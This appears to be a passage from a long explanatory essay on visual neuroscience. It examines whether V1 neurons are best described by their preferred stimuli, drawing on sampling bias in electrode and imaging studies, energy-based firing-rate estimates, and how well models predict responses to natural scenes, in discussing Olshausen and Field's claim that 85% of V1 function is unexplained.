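Butts and Goldman calculated which stimuli are best encoded by a model cell with a bell-shaped tuning curve 30 degrees wide. When the standard deviation of the response at the peak was 5% of the maximum rate, the best-encoded stimuli lay 37 degrees either side of the preferred one. When they made the noise four times larger, the best-encoded stimulus was the preferred one. With more noise, a medium-sized response becomes ambiguous, because noise could have raised the response to a poor stimulus or lowered the response to a good one. A response above the cell's usual maximum almost certainly comes from a stimulus near the peak.

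The V1 cells with the 16% background fall on the noisy side of this change. They fired an average of 39 spikes at the peak in the counting period, which for a Poisson cell means a standard deviation of 16% of the peak count. They encoded their preferred orientation best. A cell firing three times as much, with a standard deviation of 9%, encoded orientations on its flanks best, although it encoded the preferred one nearly as well. Fisher information for the average cell is greatest about 28 degrees from the peak and zero at the peak. The two results are compatible because they concern observers who know different things beforehand.

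The task can determine whether a neuron's flanks or its peak is most informative, whatever the noise level. When Butts and Goldman's model cell had to distinguish two stimuli only 6 degrees apart, the flanks were most informative at every noise level tested, including one four times higher than the level at which the peak had been best. When the two stimuli were 180 degrees apart, the peak was most informative at every noise level. The noise level determines whether the flanks or the peak is best only when many stimuli are possible.

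Pooling neurons makes each one less likely to be most informative at its peak, because averaging removes noise that the neurons do not share. Butts and Goldman examined four wind-sensitive neurons in the cricket, whose preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. At the measured noise level, a single neuron best encoded winds 67 degrees from its preferred direction. At three times that noise, it best encoded winds from its preferred direction. They also calculated how much information one neuron adds to the other three. At three times the noise, the neuron added most where its tuning curve crossed its neighbours' curves, and it added most at its peak only when the noise reached five times the measured level.

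For V1, the answer therefore depends on how many cells contribute to a judgement and how much of their noise they share. Yarrow and Seriès (2015), in *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, found that Fisher information correctly identifies the most informative stimulus when the population is large or the alternatives are close together, but can misidentify it when the population is small and noisy. Butts and Goldman cite estimates that a perceptual decision depends on anywhere from four to more than 100 neurons, a range that includes both outcomes.

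### Tasks that suit the preferred stimulus

Detection is the clearest case where a neuron is most informative at its peak, because detecting a stimulus depends on how far the response rises above the background. Suppose an observer has 200 milliseconds of spikes from the example cell, with its background of 8 spikes per second, and must decide whether a bar is present. With no bar, the cell fires 1.6 spikes on average. A bar at the preferred angle raises the average to 10, and a count of 10 favours "present" by about 20,000 to one. A bar 25 degrees away, where the cell best distinguishes small differences in angle, produces 5.5 spikes on average, and a response of that size favours "present" by only about 17 to one.

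Recordings from MT are consistent with this. Krug and colleagues describe an experiment by William Bosking and John Maunsell in which monkeys had to detect the start of coherent motion in a field of dots. The link between a cell's firing and the monkey's success was strongest for motion near the cell's preferred direction and weakened steadily as the motion direction moved further from it.

Sorting stimuli into widely separated classes is much like detection, because one of the two alternatives usually falls on the flat, untuned part of the curve. Britten, Newsome and colleagues (1996), in *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, found that when an MT cell fired more than usual, the monkey was modestly more likely to choose that cell's preferred direction. Even in such tasks, the preferred direction is only an approximate guide to which cells matter.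 Krug and colleagues point out that a cell that prefers a direction 20 degrees off leftward may distinguish left from right better than any cell that fires most for exactly leftward motion.

Barlow took faster firing to mean greater confidence that a trigger feature is present, which fits these tasks well. Jazayeri and Movshon similarly think that his labelled detectors can support coarse judgements directly, but that fine judgements require the brain to weight the cells differently. Sparse coding also concerns whether a feature is present or absent, so evidence about fine discrimination does not count against it.

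A cell's preferred stimulus does not summarize its contribution to fine discrimination, but it helps to locate that contribution. An experimenter can use the cell's preferred angle, tuning width and background rate to calculate where it is most sensitive to small changes, but the preferred angle alone is not enough.

Some cells have no peak. In many auditory cells, for example, the response rises with loudness and then levels off, so their "preferred stimulus" is any sufficiently loud sound. Yarrow and Seriès found that when noise is low, such a cell is most informative on the rising part of its curve. When noise is high and the levelled-off part covers more of the stimulus range than the part where the cell barely responds, the cell is most informative about stimuli that hardly excite it.

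## Which neurons get recorded and which are missed

Physiologists built the standard model of V1 from the cells they could find with an electrode, and Olshausen and Field argue that these cells are an unrepresentative sample. A neuron that fires rarely, or doesn't respond to bars and gratings, seldom gets into a published study, so nobody knows whether the model describes it. In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, a set of lecture slides from about 2004, Olshausen estimates that physiologists have adequately sampled about 40% of V1's neurons. That 40% is one of the two factors behind the estimate that 85% of V1's function is unexplained.

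### How an electrode passes over a cell

A metal microelectrode picks up the small voltage changes that spikes cause in the fluid around a cell. The signal fades with distance, so cells with small spikes are detectable only at shorter range. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* describes simultaneous recordings from inside and outside the same cells in the rat hippocampus, in which single neurons were detectable up to 50 micrometres from the electrode. About 100 neurons should lie within that distance, but a single recording channel usually yields fewer than ten.

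The expected number depends on how densely the cells are packed. At 40,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, a common figure for human cortex, a sphere of that radius would hold about 21. V1 is denser than most of the cortex, so the number there is probably between 21 and 100. Recordings find fewer cells than either number, but silent cells are only one explanation. The electrode may also damage tissue as it goes in, and the probe's material may insulate the electrode from cells on the far side.

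The way experimenters search for neurons adds a bias towards fast-firing cells. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* describes an experimenter slowly advancing the electrode and stopping on hearing vigorous spiking. Suppose the experimenter pauses for ten seconds at each depth and needs at least five spikes to notice a cell. With Poisson spiking, the experimenter would notice a cell that averages 1 spike per second 97% of the time, a cell that averages 0.5 56% of the time, and a cell that averages 0.1 less than once in 200 tries.

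The experimenter then tries out stimuli and usually moves on if the cell does not respond. Lab Manager's *Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way Scientists Thought, Study Finds* likens the work of the 1950s and 60s to fishing expeditions. *More than expected*, a study of the monkey's lateral geniculate nucleus, found that single electrodes and multi-channel probes sampled different populations of cells. An experimenter steers a single electrode with a search stimulus, while recording with probes mostly avoids the search. The probes also picked up cells whose spikes deflect the voltage upwards, which a detector set to trigger on downward deflections would miss.

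### The energy argument

High firing rates in published studies might mean that experimenters choose active cells, or that V1 neurons are active in general. To separate these possibilities, Olshausen and Field used an estimate of the average rate based on the brain's energy supply instead of electrode recordings. Every spike lets sodium into the cell, and pumps that run on ATP, the cell's fuel molecule, push it out again. Dividing the available ATP by the amount each spike uses gives the average rate that the cortex can sustain.

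Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, calculated how much energy rodent neurons use. BioNumbers reproduces the calculation in *ATP usage on signaling in rodents*. Each spike uses about 7.1 × 10⁸ molecules of ATP, 3.84 × 10⁸ for the spike itself and 3.28 × 10⁸ for the glutamate signalling that follows at the synapses. At 4 spikes per second, a neuron uses 2.85 × 10⁹ molecules per second for signalling, or 3.29 × 10⁹ including maintenance of the resting cell. Attwell and Laughlin assumed this firing rate, which was at the upper end of what they thought plausible, so the calculation is not evidence that rodent neurons fire that fast.

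Peter Lennie did the calculation in the other direction for the human cortex in 2003. AI Impacts, a research group that quotes his working, gives 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules of ATP per minute for the pumps, 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons and 2.2 × 10⁹ molecules per spike. The affordable rate is then

3.9 × 10²⁰ / (60 × 1.9 × 10¹⁰ × 2.2 × 10⁹) = 0.16 spikes per second.

In his section of the review by Carandini and colleagues, Olshausen cites both works for an average of about 1 spike per second in primate cortex. He notes that many published studies report background rates, with no stimulus present, well above 1. Lennie's calculation puts the average below 1.

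Later work lowered the estimate of the energy a spike uses. Attwell and Laughlin had multiplied the theoretical minimum of sodium per spike by four. BioNumbers' *Distribution of signaling-related ATP usage among different cellular mechanisms* notes that Harris and colleagues updated the estimate in 2012 because mammalian spikes use less energy than those of the squid giant axon. Removing the factor of four altogether would overcorrect, but it would lower the energy used by a rodent spike to about 4.2 × 10⁸ ATP molecules. The energy that supported 4 spikes per second would then support 6.7. The same proportional change would raise Lennie's 0.16 spikes per second to about 0.27, which is still far below the rates in V1 studies.

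A more serious difficulty is that the budget is an average over the entire cortex. V1 may well be more active than that average while an animal is looking at something, so we cannot tell from a whole-cortex figure how much of a V1 sample's activity comes from selection. Comparing the figure with background rates, as Olshausen does, reduces this problem but does not remove it.

### From a threshold to 40%

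Olshausen's slides turn the energy figure into a number of missed cells. Let the average rates of different cells follow an exponential distribution with mean μ. (Baddeley's exponential curves described something else, how the rate of a single cell varies from moment to moment.) Suppose that experimenters find every cell with an average rate above a threshold *T* and no cell below it. The fraction they find is

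∫_T^∞ (1/μ) e^(−*r*/μ) d*r* = e^(−*T*/μ).

If firing rates are exponentially distributed with mean μ and experimenters find only the cells that fire faster than a threshold *T*, those cells have a mean rate of *T* + μ, because an exponential distribution has the same shape above any cut-off. When μ is 1 spike per second, experimenters find a fraction e^(−*T*) of the cells, so with a threshold of 1 spike per second they find 37%. These cells average 2 spikes per second, twice the true mean.

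The slides plot distributions with means of both 1 and 4 spikes per second, and the choice makes a large difference:

| Threshold (spikes/s) | Cells found, true mean 1 | Measured mean | Share of all spikes from found cells | Cells found, true mean 4 | Measured mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 1.5 | 91% | 88% | 4.5 |
| 1 | 37% | 2 | 74% | 78% | 5 |
| 2 | 14% | 3 | 41% | 61% | 6 |
| 3 | 5% | 4 | 20% | 47% | 7 |

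Olshausen and Field estimate that recordings miss 50–60% of the population because of low firing rates. If the true mean is 1 spike per second, that loss corresponds to a detection threshold of 0.7 to 0.9 spikes per second and a measured mean of 1.7 to 1.9. With the same true mean, a published sample that averaged 4 spikes per second would imply a loss of about 95%. If the true mean were 4, however, thresholds of 0.7 to 0.9 would miss only 16–20% of cells. The estimate therefore depends mainly on the energy-based mean of 1.

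They add 5–10% each for cells with small spikes and cells that do not respond to the stimuli. If no cell fell into more than one group, the losses would total 60–80%, leaving 20–40%. If the losses were independent, between 32% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4) and 45% (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.5) would remain. Olshausen calls 40% a generous estimate even after allowing for overlap, and it is in the upper part of the range on either calculation.

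Counting cells also exaggerates how much activity is missing. In the model with a mean of 1 and a threshold of 1, the 63% of cells that experimenters miss produce only 26% of the spikes. For a later area that adds up its input from V1, the recorded minority would supply most of the signal. The missed cells matter more if each conveys information that the more active cells do not.

### Cells chosen for their response

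Selecting cells by firing rate changes how many a study finds, and selecting them by response also changes what they appear to do. The clearest example comes from Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues (2005), who recorded from patients with epilepsy. The patients had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, to locate the source of their seizures. The researchers showed each patient a set of pictures, picked out the cells that responded, and tested those cells with more pictures of the same person or place. One cell fired to many photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to pictures of other people. Such cells became known as "concept cells".

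The cell that responded to Jennifer Aniston may also respond to many things the experimenter didn't show. Suppose every cell in the region responds to one in 200 of the things a person can recognise, and the experimenter shows pictures of 100 of those things. The chance that a given cell responds to at least one picture is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%. Of the cells that respond, 77% respond to exactly one picture. The experimenter selects those cells and reports that each fires for one thing. If the patient recognises 20,000 things, each of these cells would respond to about 100 of them.

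Stephen Waydo and colleagues (2006) estimated from recordings in the same region that a cell responds to roughly half a percent of stimuli. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, each cell would respond to about 50 to 150 of them. The estimate can include only cells that fired often enough to be identified, and counting completely silent cells would make the code sparser still. Researchers correctly identified the Aniston cell's preferred stimulus among the pictures shown, but the inference that the cell was for that one person depended on the small number of pictures and on choosing the cell because it had responded to one of them.

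The same selection occurs in V1, with a different result. If an experimenter keeps only the cells that respond to a moving bar, every cell in the study has a preferred bar. The study can describe orientation tuning accurately without measuring how common it is in V1.

### Methods that find quiet cells

An experimenter can avoid some of these biases by finding cells through physical contact. In cell-attached recording, a glass pipette presses against the cell's membrane, so the experimenter knows a cell is there whether or not it fires. Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008), in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, used this method in awake rats and played every cell the same sounds, without searching for each cell's preferred sound.

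Half of the cells tested did not change their firing for any sound. At any instant, fewer than 5% responded strongly, meaning their firing rose by more than 20 spikes per second. For the 145 cells tested with moderately loud tones, the background rate had a median of 2.8 spikes per second and a mean of 4.9. The rates followed a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms followed a Gaussian, and 16% of the cells produced half of all the spikes.

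These results support one of Olshausen and Field's premises and weaken another. The proportion of unresponsive cells is far above their 5–10%, though a cell that doesn't respond to a limited set of tones, sweeps and natural sounds might respond to something else. The mean rate is close to the 4 spikes per second that Attwell and Laughlin assumed for rodents. Neither number applies directly to a monkey's visual cortex. The lognormal shape makes little difference to the threshold argument. With the spread that Hromádka and colleagues' figures imply, a true mean of 1 and a threshold of 1, experimenters would find about 30% of the cells and measure a mean of 2.4. With an exponential distribution, they would find 37% and measure a mean of 2.

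Some brain regions contain many silent cells. *Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells during spatial exploration* used a similar contact method in the rat hippocampus, and 163 of its 190 recordings came from silent neurons. These cells spiked readily when injected with current, so damage does not explain their silence. Olshausen's slides list seven research groups that had found extremely sparse firing, in places such as the songbird's vocal centres, the insect mushroom body and the rat's whisker cortex. None of the seven had recorded in V1, so applying their results to that area is an argument by analogy.

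Direct evidence from V1 has grown since then, including Tang's finding that few macaque cells respond strongly to any one photograph. In mice, *A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination* reports 2,373 units from probes placed across the layers of V1, of which 978 were well-isolated single cells. Their rates ran from 0.2 to 80.9 spikes per second, and the most common rate was the lowest. Because probes detect cells by their spikes, this concentration at the lowest rates suggests that they missed other cells that fired even less.

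In the largest survey of mouse visual cortex, Saskia de Vries and colleagues at the Allen Institute in Seattle (2020) imaged nearly 60,000 neurons in six visual areas while mice watched gratings, photographs and film clips. Technology Networks reported the findings under the headline *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way We Thought*, which refers to the share that the textbook model failed to describe. The largest class of cells did not respond reliably to any of the stimuli, and this class was larger in the higher visual areas.

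A result of nine in ten looks worse for the standard model than Olshausen and Field's estimate, but it combines several causes. A cell may respond to a stimulus the survey didn't include, respond only when the mouse is running or attentive, or respond to a grating in a way the imaging method misses.

### The biases of calcium imaging

The Allen survey and Tang's experiment both relied on calcium imaging, in which the glowing protein responds to the calcium that enters a cell when it fires. The protein makes a cell visible even when it is quiet, so researchers don't have to detect spikes to find it. But the method misses weak firing, and it blurs spikes that are close together because the glow takes a good fraction of a second to fade. The tissue around a cell glows too and can contaminate its signal. Scattered light makes deep cells hard to see, so many studies cover mainly the upper layers.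 Identifying cells by their responses, as Tang's group did, brings back the bias towards active cells.

The method can make cells look more selective than they are. Suppose a cell fires six spikes for one grating and two for another, a ratio of 3 to 1. For some of these proteins, over part of their range, the glow grows roughly with the square of the spike count, so the ratio in the glow would be about 9 to 1. If noise in the image then hides the smaller signal, the cell seems to respond to only one grating.

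Joshua Siegle and colleagues (2021) compared imaging and electrodes under the same standardised conditions in awake mice. For every type of stimulus, electrode recordings showed a larger fraction of responsive cells, and imaging showed sharper selectivity. Using a model to convert the electrode data from spikes into a calcium signal removed part of the difference. To make the fractions of responsive cells match, the researchers also had to exclude electrode recordings contaminated by neighbouring cells and set a minimum level of activity. An electrode that mixes the spikes of two neighbours produces one apparent cell that responds to more things than either neighbour, while imaging misses weak responses. The true fraction of responsive cells therefore probably lies between the two measurements.

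### Whether the missed cells are a different kind

All this evidence concerns how many cells experimenters miss, but the critics' conclusion about V1 also requires that the missed cells behave differently. In his section of Carandini and colleagues' review, Olshausen writes that if the low-rate neurons turn out to be substantially different, physiologists may have to revise their idea of a typical V1 cell. If the missed cells have the same kinds of receptive field and only fire less, a description of 40% of V1 cells fits the rest well enough.

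For orientation tuning, the available comparison favours the second possibility. *A method to estimate the number of neurons supporting visual orientation discrimination* starts from a single-electrode survey in which about 75% of cells in layers 2, 3 and 4B of V1 had tuning curves narrower than 30 degrees, measured from the peak to half height. Recordings from electrode arrays implanted long-term, which do not depend on an experimenter hunting for responsive cells, gave a proportion of tuned cells in layers 2 and 3 consistent with that survey. Neither method would detect a cell that stayed silent throughout. A cell can also have a preferred orientation while its responses to photographs differ widely from the standard model's predictions.

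Cortical neurons are either excitatory, raising the activity of the cells they contact, or inhibitory, lowering it, and ordinary electrode recordings cannot reliably tell them apart. Su and El-Shamayleh (2026), in *Optotagging in primate cortex uncovers excitatory and inhibitory neuron specializations*, recorded from the later visual area V4 after using viruses to give one type or the other a protein that makes the cell fire in blue light. A cell that spiked within a few milliseconds of the light was probably of the chosen type. They identified 59 excitatory cells in one macaque and 60 inhibitory cells in two others.

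Bars, spots, gratings and simple shapes drove 62% of the excitatory cells but only 38% of the inhibitory ones. Among the responsive cells, 74% of excitatory and 69% of inhibitory cells were selective for the orientation of a bar, but 37% of excitatory and only 6% of inhibitory cells were selective for curved outlines. That 6% was a single cell, which may have been an excitatory cell that the virus had mislabelled.

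Su and El-Shamayleh also recorded 165 cells at the same sites without identifying their type. These matched the excitatory cells in their selectivity for outlines, as one would expect if about 80% of cortical neurons are excitatory. The average of an ordinary sample can thus describe the majority correctly while hiding a minority cell type that behaves differently. Physiologists already knew this minority existed, however, and a low firing rate does not explain why the sample hid it, since the two types had similarly low background rates. The viruses also failed to reach the middle layer of the cortex, which receives most of the input from earlier areas. The experiment therefore does not establish that V1's quiet cells form a distinct type.

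Quiet cells are a problem for the critics too, because a very selective cell would have a low average firing rate. For example, a cell might be silent except for a burst of 10 spikes once every 100 seconds, when its particular pattern appears. It would average 0.1 spikes per second, so an experimenter listening for vigorous firing would almost certainly miss it. But all its output would come from its strongest responses, so anyone who found the pattern would have described nearly everything the cell does. If the missing 60% are like this, then the more cells electrodes have missed, the better the preferred stimulus describes V1 as a whole, and the weaker the argument that strong responses are too rare to matter.

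The missing cells may respond strongly to very few images, or they may fire occasional spikes unrelated to the image. In the second case, we learn nothing about them from their preferred stimulus. Tang's imaging supports the first possibility for the cells it could detect, since each responded strongly to very few photographs. The half of Hromádka's cells that responded to none of the sounds could be of either kind, and testing more sounds might have shown that some were selective. Cell-attached recording can find such cells but usually lasts only minutes per cell, which is too short to show thousands of images. Imaging allows enough time for thousands of images but may miss the few spikes a cell fires.

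## How much of V1's response to natural scenes is explained

Olshausen and Field estimate that 85% of V1's function is unexplained, partly because they claim that physiologists have adequately sampled only about 40% of the cells. The estimate also depends on how well models predict the sampled cells' responses to natural scenes, which Olshausen puts at 30–40%. This second figure is more reliable than the sampling estimate because anyone with a recording and a model can calculate one, but it still depends on how much of a cell's variation the modeller treats as predictable.

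### Total variance, explainable variance and predictive power

Suppose a monkey watches a film while an electrode records from a V1 cell, and a model predicts the cell's firing rate in each short time bin. The total variance is the average squared difference between the recorded rate and its mean. The model's score is the percentage of that variance it explains, which modellers usually calculate by squaring the correlation between the predicted and recorded rates. For example, a correlation of 0.73 gives a score of 53%.

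Even a perfect model would score below 100%, because the cell fires differently each time the monkey sees the same film. The response on showing *i* is

rᵢ(t) = s(t) + nᵢ(t),

where *s* is the part that repeats and *n* is the part that does not. When the experimenter averages *N* showings, the repeating part keeps its variance, σₛ², but the variance of the noise shrinks to σₙ²/*N*. The explainable variance is σₛ², and its share of the total is

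σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₙ²/*N*).

An experimenter can estimate σₛ² without a model of the cell. If the noise is independent between two showings of the same stimulus, the two responses share only *s*, so their covariance equals σₛ².

The size of the time bin strongly affects how much of the response variance is explainable. Take a Poisson cell that averages 20 spikes per second, with a rate whose standard deviation over the film equals its mean. In 14-millisecond bins, it fires 0.28 spikes on average, so the noise variance is 0.28 and the explainable variance is 0.28², or 0.078. The explainable share of the variance is 22% for a single showing and 74% for an average of ten. If the rate changed slowly enough to hold steady over 200 milliseconds, the share for a single showing in bins of that length would be 80%.

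Carandini and colleagues define predictive power as the percentage of the explainable variance that a model explains. If a model accounts for 30% of the total variance in the ten-showing average, and 74% is explainable, its predictive power is 30/74, or 41%. The same model tested on one showing would account for about 9% of the total variance, but its predictive power would still be 41%.

### One model, three kinds of stimulus

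David, Vinje and Gallant (2004), in *Natural Stimulus Statistics Alter the Receptive Field Structure of V1 Neurons*, recorded from V1 in awake macaques and fitted the same kind of model separately to each cell's responses to different kinds of stimulus. Their natural-vision movies imitated what a cell would receive as the animal looked around a still black-and-white scene, with the image jumping at each simulated eye movement. They also showed rapid random sequences of gratings, and rapid random sequences of natural images:

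| Stimulus | Spatial structure | Changes over time |
|---|---|---|
| Grating sequences | random | random |
| Natural image sequences | natural | random |
| Natural-vision movies | natural | natural |

Comparing the top two rows shows the effect of natural spatial structure, and comparing the bottom two shows the effect of natural timing.

The model splits each image into gratings of every orientation, stripe spacing and stripe position. It gives each grating a weight, positive if the grating excites the cell and negative if it inhibits it, and adds up the results. It then filters the sum over time and applies an output nonlinearity. The model applies to both simple and complex cells.

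In his section of Carandini and colleagues' review, Gallant reports that the model fitted to each kind of stimulus predicted responses to that kind better than responses to the others. The gratings that excited a cell stayed much the same across stimuli, but the pattern of inhibition changed in complicated ways when the images had natural spatial structure. Natural timing had a larger effect, changing how the cell's response unfolded over time and strengthening its short-term adaptation. The model predicted about 20% of the total variance in responses to natural-vision movies.

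A cell's preferred orientation and stripe spacing would be roughly the same whether measured with gratings or photographs. The preferred stimulus is the part of the description that transfers best between the two. What suppresses the cell and how its response develops over a fraction of a second do not transfer, and a model needs both to predict the cell's response to a film.

These changes do not prove that the cell works differently for natural images. Suppose a cell's response is the square of its filter output, *r* = *x*², and a modeller wrongly fits a straight line. If the stimuli produce outputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line has a slope of 1. If stronger stimuli produce outputs spread evenly between 0 and 2, the best line has a slope of 2. The fitted weight doubles because a line is the wrong shape, even though the cell has not changed. A correct model would give the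 same parameters for every kind of stimulus. Different parameters show that the model leaves out some nonlinearity, possibly one physiologists already know about.

### The 40% benchmark

The 20% figure is a share of total variance, so it includes noise that no model could predict. David and Gallant (2005), in *Predicting neuronal responses during natural vision*, corrected for this using recordings from 72 V1 neurons in two awake macaques. They compared two models. The linear one calculates the firing rate from the recent images as

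r(t) = max(0, Σ *h*(x, u) · *s*(x, t − u) − θ),

where *s* is the brightness of pixel *x* at a time *u* before the present, *h* is the weight the cell gives it, and θ is a threshold. The Fourier power model uses the same formula but replaces pixel brightness with the squared strength of each grating in the image. Squaring discards the position of the stripes, which is what a complex cell does.

On average, the linear model predicted 21% of the explainable variance and the Fourier power model predicted 40%. Gallant calls 40% the best estimate available in 2005 of how well conventional models account for V1's responses to natural scenes. He gives about 10% for V4, from unpublished work, though the V4 model was not designed to capture how responses develop over time.

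David and Gallant fitted the weights to about 90% of each cell's data and tested them on the rest, so a model could not score well by fitting noise. This precaution matters because an image of 18 by 18 pixels over 14 time steps already requires more than 4,000 weights. The test data for each cell lasted 5 to 10 seconds, or roughly 360 to 710 time bins, so the scores of individual cells are uncertain.

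Some features of the experiment would have lowered the score of even a good model. The movies were three to four times as wide as the receptive field, but the model received only the central part, twice the receptive field's width, so it could not account for suppression from further out. It also left out normalisation by neighbouring cells and adaptation to contrast. Noise affects the fit as well as the test, because weights estimated from limited data will be inaccurate even if the equation is right. A score of 40% is therefore a lower bound on what the standard model could predict with all its components and enough data.

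### The same feature in a photograph and in noise

*Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes* (Felsen, Touryan and colleagues, 2005) tested the standard model of the complex cell more directly, using recordings from 36 complex and 14 simple cells in V1 of anaesthetised cats. The researchers first found the one or two filters that best described each cell, then built a random pattern to match each natural image. The pattern had the same overall contrast as the photograph and resembled the cell's filters to exactly the same degree, but was otherwise noise.

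A complex cell that followed the model exactly would respond equally to a photograph and to its matched pattern, because its response would depend only on the filters. In all 14 complex cells tested this way, which had 24 filters between them, the response rose more steeply with the strength of the feature in a photograph than in the matched pattern. An observer using the cell's spikes could also detect the feature more reliably in a photograph. Simple cells showed no such difference.

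Felsen and colleagues then made images that each kept only one property of photographs. Some had the natural balance of coarse and fine detail but a random arrangement, which made them look like clouds. Others had a random balance of detail but kept the natural alignment that produces edges. Only the images with edges raised the complex cells' sensitivity. The researchers suggest that natural edges may cause less suppression from features the cell does not prefer, or that complex cells may have other excitatory filters that the analysis missed.

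The cell's preferred features are the same in both kinds of image, but how strongly they drive the cell depends on the rest of the picture. Felsen and colleagues note that a "preferred feature", as they use the term, need not be the cell's optimal stimulus. Their sample also has the bias that Olshausen and Field criticize, because they excluded cells that fired less than one spike per second.

### Where the 85% comes from

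Olshausen and Field multiplied the share of cells sampled by the share of variance explained in those cells:

0.4 × 0.3 = 12%, and 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%.

This leaves between 84% and 88% unexplained, which they rounded to 85%. In his section of the review by Carandini and colleagues, Olshausen treats 85% as an upper figure, writing that "as much as" 85% of V1 function has yet to be accounted for.

Multiplying the two shares assumes that models explain nothing about the cells that experimenters miss. If *p* is the share sampled, *e*₁ the share of variance explained in the sampled cells and *e*₂ the share that the same models would explain in the missed ones, then the average over all cells is

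*E* = *p* · *e*₁ + (1 − *p*) · *e*₂.

Olshausen and Field set *e*₂ to zero, but nobody has measured it. The table shows the results for other values of *e*₂ when *p* is 40%. The last column uses a score of 50%, to allow for better models than those of 2005.

| How well models predict the missed cells | Explained overall, if *e*₁ = 30% | If *e*₁ = 40% | If *e*₁ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 12% | 16% | 20% |
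| Half as well as the sampled cells | 21% | 28% | 35% |
| Equally well | 30% | 40% | 50% |

The estimate also weights all cells equally, regardless of firing rate. If average rates follow the exponential distribution in Olshausen's slides, the most active 40% of cells produce 77% of the spikes. Weighted by spikes instead of cells, the explained share would be 23–31%, even if models predicted none of the missed cells' responses.

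It is also unclear whether the 30–40% is a share of total or explainable variance. Olshausen calls it a share of "response variance" and cites David and colleagues' 2004 experiment. In the same review, Gallant gives about 20% of total variance for that experiment and attributes the 40% to the later study and to explainable variance. The review's conclusion gives about 35% of explainable variance for standard models of complex cells. The 30–40% range is therefore reasonable as a share of explainable variance, but too high as a share of total variance for these experiments. With Gallant's 20%, the multiplication would give 8%, but this would count noise as unexplained function.

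### Whether unexplained variance is unknown function

In the 85% estimate, "function" means the stimulus–response relation, or selectivity. A model may fail to predict part of that relation because the modeller left out a mechanism that physiologists know about, or had too little data to estimate the weights, rather than because V1 has unknown functions. Any failure that remains after allowing for these causes would be a sign of something new.

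Variance also weights a cell's responses in a particular way, because it squares their distance from the mean. For a cell whose firing rates follow an exponential distribution, with mean μ and variance μ², the share of variance that comes from the top fraction *p* of moments is

(1/μ²) ∫ₜ^∞ (*r* − μ)² (1/μ) e^(−*r*/μ) d*r* = *p* (1 + ln² *p*), where *t* = −μ ln *p*.

The top 1% of moments account for 22% of the variance but only 5.6% of the spikes. The top 10% account for 63% of the variance and 33% of the spikes. A model that predicts ordinary responses well but misses the occasional large burst will therefore get a low score. Because a large part of the unexplained variance comes from strong responses, a critic who thinks such responses are too rare to matter cannot easily use that variance to show how little we know.

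Olshausen's better evidence is how the models fail. In the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the retina and V1, a linear model predicts nearly every burst of firing and mainly gets its size wrong, which a gain control can often correct. In V1, the models usually underestimate the response, but they also fail to predict some bursts and predict others that do not occur. Olshausen thinks that adjusting the size of the predicted response cannot fix these errors, and that a better model must include the influence of other neurons recorded at the same time.

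David Tolhurst draws a different conclusion in his section of the review. He and his colleagues recorded from simple cells in anaesthetised ferrets while flashing 500 photographs for a tenth of a second each. For the best-predicted cell, a linear filter's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with the actual responses, and no photograph produced a wildly unexpected response. The photograph that drove the cell most contained the kind of edge its receptive field predicted, with light and dark reversed because the cell was responding to the picture's disappearance. Tolhurst argues that the linear model's failure irritates modellers but does not mean that physiologists fail to understand the visual cortex.

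Tolhurst's and Gallant's cases differ in the stimulus as much as in the interpretation. Tolhurst's still photograph avoids the timing problem that Gallant considers the most likely reason for his group's low scores. Tolhurst's example is also the best of its group, so it shows the linear filter at its best.

### Olshausen and Field's other charges

Olshausen and Field list five problems with the evidence about V1. The 85% figure is calculated from two numbers, one for biased sampling and one for poor prediction of responses to natural scenes. The other three problems concern how physiologists choose their stimuli, how they build theories, and how much a cell's response depends on other cells.

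Olshausen and Field object that spots, noise and gratings are ideal for studying a linear system, but V1 is not linear. In a linear system, the response to two gratings shown together is the sum of the responses to each, so the responses to a complete set of gratings predict the response to any image. Normalisation breaks this rule in V1, and nobody can test every combination of stimuli. They propose using the images that the visual system evolved to handle, assuming that these will reveal the nonlinearities that matter for seeing.

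A recent experiment supports their complaint. In *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception*, Balla, Nabbefeld and colleagues (2025) showed mice moving textures whose orientations varied over a range of 5, 25 or 45 degrees. The widest range is close to the spread they measured in photographs. About 11% of the V1 cells they imaged responded to the narrowest range, which is the most like a grating, and 21% responded to the widest. Among the 252 cells that responded to all three textures, the response to the widest was about 50% larger than the response to the narrowest. The orientation tuning of individual cells did not explain the increase, which the researchers attribute to weaker suppression from the area around the receptive field. An experiment with only gratings would have underestimated both the number of responsive cells and the strength of their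 responses.

Balla's textures are synthetic, however. The researchers varied the range of orientations and the range of stripe spacings separately, and only a wider range of orientations increased responses in the upper layers of V1. They could not have separated the two as cleanly with photographs. The experiment is therefore evidence that gratings are too narrow a choice, but not that photographs are the best replacement.

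Olshausen argues that researchers have an incentive to show where a theory fits and leave out where it fails. His example is the division into simple and complex cells, which he says may be an artefact of how physiologists analyse the data, since many cells fall somewhere between. He also doubts that V1 cells exist to detect edges. In 2005 computer vision had failed to find even the outline of an object using edge-detecting filters, and he thought V1 might instead help to infer three-dimensional surfaces from the flat image on the retina. This objection applies to naming a cell by its preferred stimulus, because a cell that responds most to a vertical edge could be contributing to an estimate of depth or shape, and its tuning curve would look the same.

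The objection about context starts with anatomy. Olshausen and Field estimate that 60–80% of the response variance in a cell of layer 4, the main input layer of V1, depends on inputs other than the lateral geniculate nucleus, mostly other V1 cells. They infer that a cell's own filter cannot be the main determinant of its response. But those other inputs also respond to the image, so a model that uses only the image may capture much of their influence. The percentage is an estimate of how much of a cell's input comes from within the cortex, and subtracting it from what an image-based model can predict would be a mistake.

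### Rust and Movshon's defence of artificial stimuli

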